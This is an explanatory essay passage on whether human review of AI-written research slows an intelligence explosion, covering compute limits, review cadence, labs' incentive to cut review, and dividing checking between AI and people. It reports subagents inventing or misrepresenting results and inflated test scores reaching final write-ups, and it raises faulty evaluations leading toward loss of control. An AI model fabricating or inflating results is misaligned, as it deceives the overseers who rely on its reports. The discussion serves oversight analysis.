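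Computing power could limit research even if nobody had to review anything. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a runaway acceleration, because new methods need large experiments. If a laboratory's chips are all busy, it gains little when agents write the next experiment in a minute instead of a day. It might gain more from people who are good at choosing which experiments to run.

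Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes quickly shrinks towards zero. Human judging would prevent that. If people needed two months to test each model before it helped build the next, there could be at most six rounds a year. But if each round doubled the efficiency of AI systems, efficiency could still grow 64-fold in a year. A review limit could therefore rule out the most extreme forecasts and still leave room for very fast progress.

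### What output counts leave out

Like the software firms, a laboratory could get past a review limit by reviewing less. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a strong reason to remove people from the process.

Suppose a laboratory's agents propose 40 changes a month to the way it trains models, and 10 of them have a hidden fault. Reviewers have time to check 20, of which five are faulty. They catch four of the faulty ones, so the laboratory adopts the other 16 changes, including one with a fault. If it stopped reviewing, it would adopt all 40, including the 10 faulty ones. It would count 150% more finished work but have ten times as many faults.

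In ordinary software, customers find many of the faults that reviewers miss. Bug reports did not rise significantly at the firms in the November version of the Harvard study, but those firms still had people reviewing the code. A fault in AI research could stay hidden for longer. If it affects the tests a laboratory uses to judge its models, a worse model may look better and may then help to build the next one. Anthropic raises a related worry about misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. Misalignment is rare in today's models, but it could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

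Some of this checking doesn't need a person. In the research by Kirgis and colleagues, agents working under a main agent invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five cases. But in Epoch AI's test, the inflated scores reached the final write-ups, and people had to find them.

Companies can divide the work between AI and people. According to O'Reilly, the team that makes Claude Code lets AI handle style, simple bugs and tests, and sends code that affects security or legal risk to people who know those areas. A laboratory could similarly judge changes meant only to speed up training by timing them, and have people check any change to its training data or safety tests.
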